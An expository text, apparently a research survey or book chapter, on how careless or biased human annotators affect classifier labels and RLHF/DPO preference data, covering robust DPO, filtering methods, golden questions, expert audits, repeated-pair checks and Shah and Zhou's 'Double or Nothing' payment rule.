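None of these methods can help if all the annotators guess. A guessed label has the same probabilities whatever the photograph shows, so dogs and cats get the same mix of labels. Collective reliability is zero, and a majority vote is still a guess no matter how many votes are collected. In the Dawid–Skene model, every possible set of true answers fits the data equally well, and in confident learning, the classifier can learn only how often each label occurs.

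Loss correction fails when an annotator guesses, even if the guesses favor one label, because the formula divides by 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋, which is then zero. Someone who answers "dog" 90% of the time without looking mislabels 10% of the dogs and 90% of everything else, so the two error rates add up to one. A requester who checked only the dogs would see 90% accuracy and think this annotator was very good.

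## What careless preferences do to an aligned language model

An annotator who compares two chatbot answers carelessly may record a preference that nobody holds, and RLHF or DPO then trains the language model to satisfy it. The harm depends mostly on whether the careless choices are random or tend to favor the same kind of answer.

### How guessing shrinks the reward gap

*How Humans Help LLMs* applies the effort level, written η, to preference pairs, and treats every careless choice as a coin toss. Let p be the probability that a careful annotator prefers response 1. The share of labels that favour response 1 is then

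ηp + (1 − η)·½ = ½ + η(p − ½)

Suppose that 80% of careful annotators prefer response 1 and that the effort level is 60%, so the other 40% of labels are coin tosses. Response 1 then gets 68% of the labels, 48% from careful choices and 20% from coin tosses. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds. The true gap is ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39, but the labels imply ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75, so the reward model learns only about half of the difference in quality. DPO has the same problem. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) shows that the gap DPO learns is the log-odds of the noisy labels.

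Guessing shrinks the largest gaps the most, as these examples with an effort level of 60% show:

| Careful annotators who prefer response 1 | Labels that favour it | True gap | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 77% | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

When 40% of labels are coin tosses, the learned reward gap between two responses can't exceed 1.39, because even if all careful annotators agree, the coin tosses give 20% of the labels to the other response. So if every annotator who reads both answers rejects the one with dangerous instructions, the reward model still learns a preference no stronger than an 80–20 split.

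Uniform guessing still preserves the order of the responses. Whenever p is above one half, so is the share of labels favoring the better response, and with enough pairs the reward model scores that response higher. A developer can also undo some of the shrinkage by lowering β, the penalty in RLHF for moving away from the starting model, because halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β. This doesn't fully correct the rewards because large gaps have shrunk more than small ones.

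### When careless annotators lean the same way

Now suppose that careless annotators pick the longer response 90% of the time instead of tossing a coin. The shorter response is better, and 60% of careful annotators prefer it. At an effort level of 60%, the shorter response wins 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40% of the labels. The reward model then learns a gap of 0.41 in favour of the longer response, when the true gap is 0.41 in favour of the shorter one, and the language model learns to write longer, worse answers. Collecting more labels makes the estimated gap more precise but doesn't correct its sign.

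A confident tone could mislead hurried annotators in the same way. Position on the screen can also influence people. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, without mentioning position as a reason. Requesters can easily deal with position bias by showing the responses in random order. Someone who always clicks on the left then picks the better response half the time, the same as guessing. Requesters can't randomize length or tone in this way.

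Paying for effort would fix the example above, since only the careless annotators favoured length. It would not help if careful annotators also find long answers impressive or confident ones convincing, because the bias is then part of p and annotators working at full effort would reproduce it.

Random labeling errors can also produce a systematic bias during training. Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset after swapping the labels on a random share of the pairs. The correlation between a response's length and its reward was 0.16 with clean labels and 0.39 with half the labels swapped, which makes them pure noise. The two figures use different correlation measures, so the comparison is rough, but the reward model trained on noise evidently ranked responses partly by length.

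### Disagreement that looks like error

The effort model also shows why noise is so hard to measure. If two annotators have the same effort level, they agree on a pair with probability

½ + 2η²(p − ½)²

Two fully careful annotators agree 68% of the time on a pair that splits opinion 80–20. Two annotators with an effort level of 60% also agree 68% of the time on a pair where all careful people prefer the same response. In both cases 80% of the labels favour one response, so the reward model learns the same gap between the two responses. The noise rate is zero in the first case and 20% in the second, but a requester who sees only the labels can't tell which case produced them.

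The problem is worst when p is near one half. If careful annotators split 55–45, two of them will agree only 50.5% of the time, and a requester who treats the majority answer as correct will count 45% of honest labels as mistakes.

Such close calls are common. *How Humans Help LLMs* estimates p for four preference datasets, partly with trained preference models. Most pairs have no clear winner in PKU, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, while most pairs in Skywork have one.

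Agreement on HH-RLHF can be lower than the 63% that Anthropic's team found between its crowdworkers and researchers. Wu asked 50 people on the research platform Prolific to judge 20 HH-RLHF pairs each, and their choices matched the recorded labels only 56.1% of the time. If every pair had one right answer and everyone were equally accurate, that would imply a noise rate of about 33%. But the original annotators had taken part in the conversations and knew what they wanted from them, while Wu's participants had only read them, so some of the mismatch probably reflects real differences in judgment rather than carelessness.

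Wu also found reason to doubt that annotators have settled preferences. On four of the 20 pairs, Wu asked participants to explain their choice but showed them the response they had rejected, labelled as their selection. They failed to object 91% of the time. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer for being "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors. The effort model assumes that a careful person has a preference to report, but some of these people apparently made up reasons for a preference they didn't have. Still, they could no longer see both responses, so some may have chosen carefully and then forgotten which one they chose.

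### How many preference labels are wrong?

Papers on this subject often state that more than 20% of preference labels are noisy. *How Humans Help LLMs* makes this claim and cites four papers from 2023. The table of noise rates in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) includes figures from the same four papers, and those figures all describe preferences from reward models or AI judges. The table's only entry for human annotators is 19% to 37%, for crowdworkers on MT-Bench, a test of chatbots.

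Even that range includes differences in taste as well as errors, because Gao and colleagues count a preference as noisy if it differs from the ground truth, such as an expert's preference. Later papers state the claim more strongly. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) cites Gao and colleagues, among others, for the statement that 20% to 40% of the pairs in open datasets may be corrupted. This evidence doesn't establish that the share of careless human labels is that high, though it could be.

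Automatic estimates vary too much to establish how common careless labels are. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran confident learning on five datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP, which also has human labels. A high figure may mean that annotators were careless, or only that the classifier couldn't predict their preferences. A low figure may not mean that preferences are clear, since *How Humans Help LLMs* found many close calls in PKU and HelpSteer. The two analyses also measure different things, because Pan and colleagues scored responses individually rather than in pairs.

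There is better evidence that many of the recorded preferences are unhelpful for training. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the labels that differed from a model's, which were 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. DPO on the altered labels produced better models than DPO on the originals. This suggests that the reversals corrected more errors than they introduced, but the same result could also occur if the judge of the finished models favored the same kinds of responses as the model used to change the labels.

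Some of these errors do not come from annotators, so paying annotators more would not prevent them. Wu reports that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from a language model, affected which response counted as preferred in nearly half of the examples, and that people found it only by inspecting the data months after release.

### What happens when researchers add noise

As with classifiers, researchers usually measure the damage by adding errors themselves. Gao and colleagues did this in 2024 for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering helpfully in a dialogue. They sampled eight responses to each prompt from a language model with 770 million parameters and grouped them into four pairs. They used a much larger reward model to determine which response in each pair was truly better. They then simulated annotators who reported these preferences with noise rates from 5%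 to 50%, and trained the language model on the reports with DPO. They measured the win rate, which was the share of prompts on which the large reward model scored the trained model's response above the original model's.

Ten extra percentage points of noise cut the win rate by 30 points, the drop cited in the paper's abstract, only when more than 40% of the labels were already wrong. Below 30% noise, the same increase lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Even at 45% noise, which corresponds to annotators who are careful with one pair in ten, the trained model still beat the original more than half the time, but at 50% noise, training made the model worse.

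Gao and colleagues added the errors in three ways. They flipped labels at random, made errors more likely when the responses were close in quality, and added random error to the scores behind the preferences. All three did similar harm at the same noise rate. Wu's results seem to conflict with this. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps produced a model that ranked 40% of test pairs differently from one trained on clean labels. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps changed the ranking of only 23%. The results probably differ because Gao and colleagues' simulated annotators were still more likely to be right than wrong on every pair, whereas Wu's corrupted labels were wrong on every close pair and so taught the model the opposite preference.

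More recent experiments with random noise have mostly found reward models fairly robust. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), researchers replaced some of the labels for an eight-billion-parameter reward model with random ones, which is very close to lowering the effort level. With 25% random labels, the model scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and remained competitive with one trained on the original labels. It scored 0.757 with 50% random labels and 0.532, close to chance, when all the labels were random.

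Zhang and colleagues flipped 20% and 40% of the labels for a three-billion-parameter reward model. These rates correspond to effort levels of 60% and 20%. Average accuracy over five tests fell from 72.6% to 67.8% at the lower flip rate and to 62.8% at the higher one. For models trained directly with DPO, flipping 20% of the labels lowered the win rate from 86.0% to 83.5% on helpfulness and from 71.0% to 69.5% on harmlessness, counting ties as half a win.

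Errors that depend on the content of a pair can do more damage. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes experiments in which the chance of a flipped preference varied from item to item. Accuracy fell sharply for all existing methods as flips increased, and DPO was among the most sensitive.

#### Damage that accuracy does not reveal

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. Random noise shrinks the gaps between scores but keeps the scores in the same order, so accuracy can stay high while the reward model becomes much less informative. Wu tested models with 86 million and two billion parameters. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, but its average reward gap halved when about 16% were swapped. The larger model's gap halved at about 33%. The effort model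 predicts that small gaps halve at 25%, between these two results.

Wu then tested whether this affected the responses people would get. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 candidates, a corrupted reward model selected the one it scored highest, and a reward model trained on the unaltered labels scored the selected response. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the selection improved the responses, and at 50% it was no better than picking at random. But the corrupted reward models' scores kept rising as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would think the selection was working.

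*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a variant of DPO. Added noise barely changed the models' accuracy on test pairs, and raised it slightly in one version, but the win rate of their responses fell.

The premise that noise is harmful is therefore weaker for preference labels than for photograph labels, at least when the noise is random and affects 20% of the labels or fewer. A bonus that raised the effort level from 60% to 100% would have raised the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' reward models by about five points and the win rate of their DPO models by about two. Shared biases are more worrying, but paying for effort is less likely to remove them. All of these experiments used models with eight billion parameters or fewer, so they are only indirect evidence about the largest models.

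### Robust DPO

A developer who knows the noise rate can correct for it during training. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply to preferences the loss correction that Natarajan and colleagues had developed for classifiers. Write L(recorded) for the ordinary DPO loss on a pair as the annotator labelled it, L(reversed) for the loss with the label swapped, and ε for the share of labels that are flipped. The corrected loss is

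[ (1 − ε)·L(recorded) − ε·L(reversed) ] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the ordinary loss on clean labels.

Suppose every careful annotator prefers response 1 but 20% of the labels are wrong, and the model currently gives response 1 an 80% chance of being preferred. In ordinary DPO, a correct label pushes the model towards response 1 with a strength of 0.2, and a wrong label pushes it away with a strength of 0.8. The average push is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, so the model stops improving at 80%. Robust DPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the strength of every push, where ε is the share of wrong labels. Here that adds 0.33, so correct labels push with a strength of 0.53 and wrong ones with 1.13. The average push is then 0.8 × 0.53 − 0.2 × 1.13 = 0.20, the same as with clean labels.

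An older method, conservative DPO, makes the model less certain of every label. Its loss is (1 − ε)·L(recorded) + ε·L(reversed), which subtracts ε from the strength of each label's push on the model. This limits the damage from any single wrong label but shrinks the learned gaps even more than ordinary DPO does. In the example at the start of this section, where the true gap was 1.39, ordinary DPO learns a gap of 0.75, conservative DPO 0.44 and robust DPO 1.39.

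#### What the correction needs to know

The correction depends on ε, the noise rate the developer assumes. If the developer in that example assumes 10% when the true rate is 20%, robust DPO learns a gap of 0.97. If the developer assumes 30%, it learns 2.94, more than twice the true gap. If the assumed rate is above 32%, the corrected loss has no minimum, and training widens the gap indefinitely.

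Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their proofs that the developer knows ε, and in practice they choose the value that works best on held-out data. But the developer can't tell from the labels how much of the disagreement is noise. Suppose fully careful annotators split 80–20, and the developer wrongly assumes that 15% of their labels are flipped. Robust DPO will treat the split as 93–7, and the model will mostly ignore what a fifth of careful people wanted.

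Correcting the loss doesn't restore the information that guessing destroyed, either. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for a simplified class of models, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels. This is the same factor as for classifiers.

#### Results

In the main experiment, a small language model, GPT-2 Large, learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment. They flipped each label with a probability of 40% and trained on 10,000 pairs. After 1,000 training steps, the average sentiment score was 0.88 for ordinary DPO, 0.83 for conservative DPO and 0.99 for robust DPO, the same score as DPO trained on clean labels. Applying the same correction to the reward model in RLHF raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94.

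This test suited the method unusually well, because every pair had a right answer and the flips were uniform. The second, more realistic experiment used Anthropic's dialogue data with no added noise. The true noise rate was therefore unknown, and an assumed rate of 10% worked best. With the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, ordinary DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 45.8%, conservative DPO by 39.2% and robust DPO by 51.2%. Robust DPO's advantage over ordinary DPO was useful but much smaller than in the first test.

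It also shrinks or disappears in some later comparisons. Zhang and colleagues tested the corrections on reward models, along with ROPO, which alternates noise-tolerant training with filtering, and their own filtering method, CRM. These are the average accuracies:

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Conservative correction | 72.6% | 69.9% | 61.9% |
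| Robust correction | 74.1% | 70.0% | 62.3% |
| ROPO | 73.2% | 69.7% | 57.7% |
| CRM | 76.9% | 74.2% | 68.2% |

The robust correction helps by about two points at 20% noise and not at all at 40%, where the theory predicts the largest gain. This may be because the correction makes training more erratic, as it does for classifiers. For models trained directly on preferences, robust DPO was still the best of the existing methods, with an average win rate of 71.6%, compared with 76.3% for CRM.

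Other methods allow the noise to vary between pairs. The method in *When Human Preferences Flip* estimates a separate flip probability for each pair and outperformed robust DPO when the flips depended on the item. Qu and colleagues' method learns how much weight to give each pair without any clean labels, and its gains over other versions of DPO were larger at medium and high noise. It translates the prompt into Chinese and back, and favours weights that keep the model's preference between the two responses the same under both wordings. A model that always prefers the longer response would pass this check, though, since the responses don't change.

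*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) describes another variant, which also beat ordinary DPO under high noise. But the comparison relied on a reward model's scores, which the paper acknowledges are an imperfect measure of quality.

### Filtering out doubtful pairs

Developers can also discard the labels they distrust. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs in which one response was clearly better. At a confidence threshold of 80%, this removed more than half of the data but still improved the trained model when the errors were concentrated in close pairs. Filtering didn't help when labels were flipped uniformly, because errors were then as common among clear pairs as among close ones. The researchers measured confidence with the same reward model that defined the right answers, and a real developer has no such model.

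CRM replaces that ideal judge with two reward models that filter each other's training data. In each batch of pairs, each model selects the pairs whose labels it rates most probable, and the other model trains on them. The second model matters because a model that selects its own training data will keep the labels that match its mistakes. With 40% of the HH-RLHF labels flipped, a self-filtering model scored 67.6% on RewardBench and CRM scored 74.4%.

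Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, compares each label with those of similar texts and excludes the worst-fitting labels, which make up a set fraction of the data. *CleanRM* (2026) used SelectiveRM to train a reward model on PKU-SafeRLHF, then used that reward model to train an eight-billion-parameter language model. The language model scored 0.727 for safety on HarmBench, which tests responses to harmful requests, compared with 0.665 after ordinary reward training. CleanRM's own method, which uses a small amount of clean feedback, did even better.

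Filters handle disagreement and shared bias poorly. Zhang and colleagues found that the pairs with the most uncertain predictions from their reward models included many that people also find hard to judge, and CRM treats such pairs as noise. Discarding them may make training more efficient, but it also removes honest minority preferences. Like confident learning, filters also miss biases that most annotators share, such as a preference for long answers. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) describes a useful test for this, which flips labels according to response length as well as at random.

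CRM also needs a noise rate to decide how many pairs to drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating it by having experts or a stronger language model relabel a random 5% of the data. If experts do the relabelling, a developer with 100,000 pairs would need 5,000 careful human judgements before filtering could begin.

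## Paying annotators by checking their work

Requesters who want to pay more for careful labels need to tell them from careless ones. Checking every label would mean doing the job twice, so they check a sample. They can mix in items with known answers, have an expert judge some of the same items, or show an annotator the same item twice and compare the answers.

One formula covers all of these checks. If an annotator with effort level η tosses a coin whenever they are careless, they pass a single check with probability

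(1 + cη) / 2

where c measures how informative the check is. At c = 1, a fully careful annotator always passes and a guesser passes half the time. At c = 0, both pass half the time and the check is worthless. *How Humans Help LLMs* derives the formula for expert audits and repeated items. It also holds, with c = 1, for items that every careful person would get right.

### Golden questions

A golden question is an item with a known answer, mixed in with ordinary work. Golden questions are easy to find for photographs of dogs but not for preference pairs, because careful people disagree about many pairs. If careful annotators split 60–40 on a pair, 40% of them would fail it as a golden question.

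*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to find golden questions, which are pairs with clear answers. The model scores both responses, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores into a probability, p̂, that people prefer response 1. The certainty of the pair is 2·|p̂ − ½|, which is zero for an even split and close to one when p̂ is near 0 or 1. The requester takes the most certain pairs and can ask experts to remove any that look doubtful. These pairs come from the dataset the annotators are labelling, so they resemble the rest of the work. This matters because annotators who can spot the golden questions need to be careful only with those.

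To test the method, the researchers compared a reward model's choices with the recorded preferences in six datasets. In most datasets, the two matched on more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs, but less often across all pairs. Two smaller reward models gave similar results.

The conditions of this test were somewhat favorable. The labels in UltraFeedback, one of the six datasets, come from GPT-4, not people. For PKU-SafeRLHF, the researchers kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, and counted the safe one as preferred. Even if the match is 95%, one golden question in twenty has a disputed answer, which is a good reason to have experts check the golden questions.

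Choosing pairs by certainty also makes the golden questions the easiest pairs in the dataset. An annotator who rejects obviously dangerous answers but guesses when the difference is subtle will pass them all. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats effort as constant across pairs. The reward model's biases are another problem. If it has learned to favour long answers, some of its most certain pairs will be ones where it scores the longer answer higher, and annotators with the same bias will do well on them.

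#### The Prolific experiment

Liu and colleagues recruited 90 people on Prolific and asked them to choose the safer of two responses. Each person judged nine pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, including two golden questions. For 45 people, the golden questions were pairs for which a reward model gave one answer a probability above 99.99%. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence stating which response to select to get the bonus. Survey designers often use such instructed checks to catch people who aren't reading. The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the researchers measured quality by accuracy on those pairs.

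| Type of golden question | Accuracy of those who passed both | Accuracy of those who failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by reward model | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed check | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The golden questions chosen by the reward model were better at separating good annotators from bad ones, but the evidence for this is weak. Each person judged only seven ordinary pairs, so a gap of 11 points is less than one pair per person. The two gaps differ by 4.1 points, and the standard error of that difference would be about five points even if half the people in each group had failed, which is close to the best case for precision.

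Instructed checks can also fail people who compare the responses carefully. The researchers picked at random which response the extra sentence named, and in one case people were instructed to select advice on humiliating a former partner on social media. Someone who skimmed the prompt but read both responses closely would have chosen the safer one and failed.

Both groups received the same base payment and could earn a bonus worth half as much by answering both golden questions correctly. According to the task description, the bonus depended on an attention check that looked like the other questions. Nobody worked for a flat rate, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus made people more careful. Liu and colleagues interpret the larger gap as a sign that the real golden questions had a stronger influence on behaviour, but the gap measures only how well the questions sort people. Measuring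 that influence would require comparing the average accuracy of everyone in each group.

Two golden questions are also too few to determine someone's pay. A guesser gets both right 25% of the time, and an annotator at 80% effort does so 81% of the time. If the bonus requires a perfect score, it takes 29 golden questions to deny the second annotator the bonus 95% of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred, because annotators can attack a small set more easily.

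But requiring a perfect score is only fair if the answers are beyond dispute. If careful people give the expected answer 95% of the time, only 23% of them would answer all 29 questions correctly. The requester then has to allow a few mistakes and use more golden questions to compensate.

### Why expert audits need so many pairs

The usual way to check preference labels, according to *How Humans Help LLMs*, is to have an expert, such as a manager or a senior annotator, inspect some of them. The expert doesn't need an answer key, but can learn very little from many preference pairs about whether the annotator was careful.

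Suppose one annotator is careful with every pair, and another is careful with 80% of them and guesses at random on the rest. When careful people split 95–5 on a pair, the first annotator picks the popular response 95% of the time and the second picks it 86% of the time. When careful people split 60–40, the figures are 60% and 58%, so it takes a great many such pairs to tell the two annotators apart.

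The paper proves a limit on how well any audit can do. An audit can go wrong by passing the careless annotator or by failing the careful one. However the expert makes the decision, the two error probabilities add up to at least

½ · exp(−nD)

where n is the number of audited pairs. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different the two annotators' labels look on an average pair. For the two annotators above, this is how many pairs it takes before the limit falls to 10%:

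| How careful people split on every pair | D | Pairs needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 95–5 | 0.0586 | 28 |
| 75–25 | 0.0064 | 251 |
| 60–40 | 0.0008 | about 1,940 |

Real datasets mix close and clear pairs, so the researchers also calculated the limit for the four datasets whose splits they had estimated. PKU, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, which have many close pairs, needed between 100 and 500 audited pairs per annotator to bring the errors down to a reasonable level. Skywork needed far fewer.

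These numbers are calculated rather than measured in real audits, and they are a best case because the calculation assumes the auditor knows exactly how careful people would split on every pair, which no real auditor does. To assess an annotator who labels 1,000 pairs a week, an expert would have to inspect a few hundred of them every week. A requester who can afford that could pay the expert to do the labelling instead, but the expert's work would then need checking too.

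In practice, an expert usually labels the same pairs as the annotator, and the requester counts how often they agree. For one pair,

c = 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½)

where p is the probability that a careful annotator prefers response 1 and pₑ is the probability that the expert does. The average of c over all the pairs is the alignment coefficient. It is only 0.2 if careful annotators and the expert both split about 72–28 on every pair and lean the same way. A fully careful annotator then agrees with the expert 60% of the time, and one with an effort level of 80% agrees 58% of the time.

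The coefficient c can even be negative. Suppose that 70% of careful annotators prefer the blunter of two answers, and the expert has a 70% chance of preferring the gentler one. Then c is −0.16, and a careful annotator agrees with the expert 42% of the time, while a guesser agrees 50% of the time. If annotators were paid for agreement on pairs like these, they would earn more on average by guessing than by reading the answers carefully. This could easily happen if the expert and the annotators come from different countries or professions.

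### Asking the same question twice

*How Humans Help LLMs* proposes checking annotators against their own earlier answers. The requester repeats some pairs later in the batch and counts how often each annotator gives the same answer. An annotator with unusual but stable preferences passes this check, while one who guesses changes their answer half the time.

Even careful people sometimes change their minds, and the paper uses δ to describe how often. A careful annotator gives two different answers with probability δ/2, so δ = 0 means perfect consistency and δ = 1 means that the second answer is no better than a coin toss. The annotator is careful with a share η of the repeated pairs and matches their first answer on those with probability 1 − δ/2. On the rest they match it half the time. The overall rate of agreement is

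η(1 − δ/2) + (1 − η)·½ = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

This is the general formula with c = 1 − δ. If δ is 0.1, a fully careful annotator repeats their answer 95% of the time, and one with an effort level of 80% repeats it 86% of the time.

The next table compares the checks. The last column gives the approximate number of checked items a requester would need to tell these two annotators apart by counting passes, with a 5% chance of each kind of mistake.

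| Check | Effort 100% | Effort 80% | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions with undisputed answers (c = 1) | 100% | 90% | 29 |
| Repeated pairs, δ = 0.1 (c = 0.9) | 95% | 86% | 110 |
| Expert, alignment 0.5 | 75% | 70% | 860 |
| Expert, alignment 0.2 | 60% | 58% | 6,500 |

The expert figures are higher than the earlier range of 100 to 500 because a simple count gives close pairs the same weight as clear ones. Repetition looks very attractive by comparison, because for an annotator who labels 1,000 pairs, 110 repeats add 11% to the cost of the labels and require no expert.

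#### What the repeat rate assumes

The requester has to know δ to work out the effort level. An agreement rate of 86% implies an effort level of 80% if δ is 0.1, but only 72% if δ is zero. The paper argues that δ should be small for someone who is paying attention, and its economic calculations use 0.02.

It may not be so small for close calls. Careful people might split 72–28 on a pair because 72% of them have a settled preference for one response, or because each of them is torn and would choose that response 72% of the time if asked repeatedly. In the second case, a careful annotator gives the same answer twice with probability 0.72² + 0.28², or about 60%. Asking twice is then no more informative than checking against an expert with an alignment of 0.2. Wu's experiment, in which people defended answers they had rejected, suggests that at least some preferences are unsettled.

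The formula also assumes that an annotator who was careful with a pair the first time is careful the second time. If they decide afresh each time, the chance that both answers are careful is η², which replaces η in the formula. Someone with an effort level of 80% then repeats their answer 79% of the time, not 86%, and the requester would estimate their effort at 64%. An annotator who recognises a repeated pair can also copy their earlier guess, which raises the estimate.

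#### The annotator who always picks the longer answer

Suppose an annotator never reads the responses and always selects the longer one. Their effort level is zero, but they give the same answer to every repeated pair, so they pass 100% of the checks. A careful annotator with δ = 0.1 passes 95%. For the annotator who always selects the longer response, the formula gives an effort level of 111%.

The check fails because the formula assumes that careless annotators choose at random. An annotator who follows any fixed rule based on the responses, such as choosing the longer one, will pass. The requester can catch someone who always clicks on the left by swapping the two responses when the pair comes back, but swapping doesn't change which response is longer. These careless labels are more harmful than random ones because they can reverse what a reward model learns.

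Paying annotators to answer repeated pairs consistently would encourage more of them to always pick the longer answer, because that is the easiest way to earn the bonus. Few have a reason to do this when repeated pairs are used only for monitoring.

Golden questions can catch annotators who follow a fixed rule if the requester chooses the questions with such rules in mind. If the shorter response is correct in half of them, an annotator who always picks the longer response gets half of them wrong, just as a guesser would. Whether an expert catches this annotator depends on how often the expert prefers longer answers. A requester could therefore use repeated pairs to detect random clicking and a smaller number of golden questions to detect fixed rules.

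### Double or nothing

With golden questions, a requester can also pay annotators for admitting that they don't know an answer. A blank is better for the requester than a guess, but annotators paid for every completed item have no reason to leave any blank.

Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a payment rule that makes skipping worthwhile. In one of their tasks, annotators judged whether each of 21 photographs showed the Golden Gate Bridge. Three of the photographs were golden questions, and the annotators didn't know which. The bonus started at 5.9 cents. Each correct answer to a golden question raised it by 50%, a single wrong answer to one reduced it to zero, and choosing "I'm not sure" left it unchanged.

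An annotator who is 80% sure of an answer should give it, because that multiplies their expected bonus by 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. At 60% sure, they should skip, because answering would multiply it by 0.9. The break-even point is 1/1.5, or about 67%. In general, the requester picks a threshold T and multiplies the bonus by 1/T for each correct answer. An annotator maximises their expected bonus by answering when they are more than T sure and skipping otherwise, whatever they do on the other questions. With two options, T has to be above 50%, because nobody is less than 50% sure of their preferred answer.

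#### Why no other rule works

Under this rule, one mistake wipes out the whole bonus. That seems harsh, but Shah and Zhou prove that this is the only rule that satisfies two modest requirements. The first is that people do best by answering when their confidence is above the threshold and skipping when it is below. The second, which they call "no free lunch", is that someone who gets every golden question they attempt wrong receives the minimum payment. The proof also assumes that payments never fall below that minimum, taken as zero here.

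Someone who is exactly T sure has to be indifferent between answering and skipping. Whatever the results on the other golden questions, this means that

T × (payment if right) + (1 − T) × (payment if wrong) = payment if skipped

If an annotator gets one golden question wrong and skips all the others, no free lunch sets their payment at zero. Now suppose they had answered one of the skipped questions. The right-hand side of the equation is zero, and neither payment on the left can be negative, so both must be zero. The annotator gets nothing even if the second answer is right. Repeating this step for each remaining question shows that a single wrong answer reduces the payment to zero, no matter how many others are right.

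If a wrong answer pays nothing, a right answer must pay 1/T times as much as a skip to satisfy the equation. This gives the multiplication rule.

This rule also pays guessers the least of all the rules that have the same maximum payment and make people answer and skip as intended. In the bridge task, a guesser has a one in eight chance of getting all three golden questions right and earning the maximum of about 20 cents, so the average bonus is 2.5 cents. A rule that added points for each question, with the same maximum and threshold, would pay a guesser about 10 cents on average.

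Someone who skips every question still receives 5.9 cents. Some such payment is unavoidable, because if skipping everything paid nothing extra, people who were unsure about every question would have nothing to lose by guessing. Shah and Zhou prove that no payment rule could then make them skip.

The rule also gives people more reason to look closely. Someone who raises their accuracy from 70% to 90% on every photograph increases their expected bonus from 6.8 to 14.5 cents. In the comparison group, which earned five cents for each correct golden question, the same improvement would have raised the expected bonus only from 10.5 to 13.5 cents.

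#### Overconfidence and bad luck

The argument assumes that annotators know how likely they are to be right. Shah and Zhou simulated annotators whose confidence was slightly inaccurate and found that skipping still reduced errors. But those inaccuracies were random, and people who are systematically overconfident, such as someone who feels 90% sure but is right 60% of the time, would answer questions they ought to skip.

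In a second version of the rule, annotators mark how sure they are of each answer they give. In the bridge task, an answer marked "absolutely sure" raised the bonus by 50% if it was correct and reduced it to zero if it was wrong, while one marked "moderately sure" raised it by 40% or halved it. An annotator maximising their expected bonus would choose "moderately sure" when they were between 56% and 83% confident.

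The scheme also requires the annotator to care only about the average payment. Someone who is right 90% of the time on questions they answer keeps their bonus 73% of the time with three golden questions and 48% with seven. Shah and Zhou reply that a worker who completes tens to hundreds of tasks a day, each worth a few tens of cents, will soon earn close to the average. This is a good argument for small tasks, but it is less convincing for the expert projects that now take several hours per item, where losing one bonus could mean losing a day's pay.

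Preference pairs are riskier still, because honest people can disagree with the recorded answer. If careful annotators have a 95% chance of matching the recorded answer on each of seven golden questions, 30% of them will lose the whole bonus without having made a mistake. The rule was designed for questions with exactly one correct answer, so a requester who uses it for preferences needs golden questions that almost nobody disputes.

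### Did better pay produce better labels?

Shah and Zhou tested their rule on Mechanical Turk between June and October 2013. For each of nine tasks, they hired 35 people under each of three arrangements, for a total of 945 completed tasks. The first group had to answer every question and earned a fixed amount for each correct golden question. The second group could skip questions and earned a bonus set by the multiplication rule. The third group also reported their confidence. Everyone received a few cents for taking part. The table shows the largest bonus available to the first two groups.

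| Task | Questions | Golden questions | Largest bonus, paid per correct answer | Largest bonus, multiplication with skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 21 | 3 | 15¢ | 20¢ |
| Number plates | 18 | 4 | 40¢ | 50¢ |
| Dog breeds | 85 | 7 | 56¢ | $1.00 |
| Heads of countries | 20 | 4 | 10¢ | 20¢ |
| Flags | 126 | 8 | 32¢ | 51¢ |
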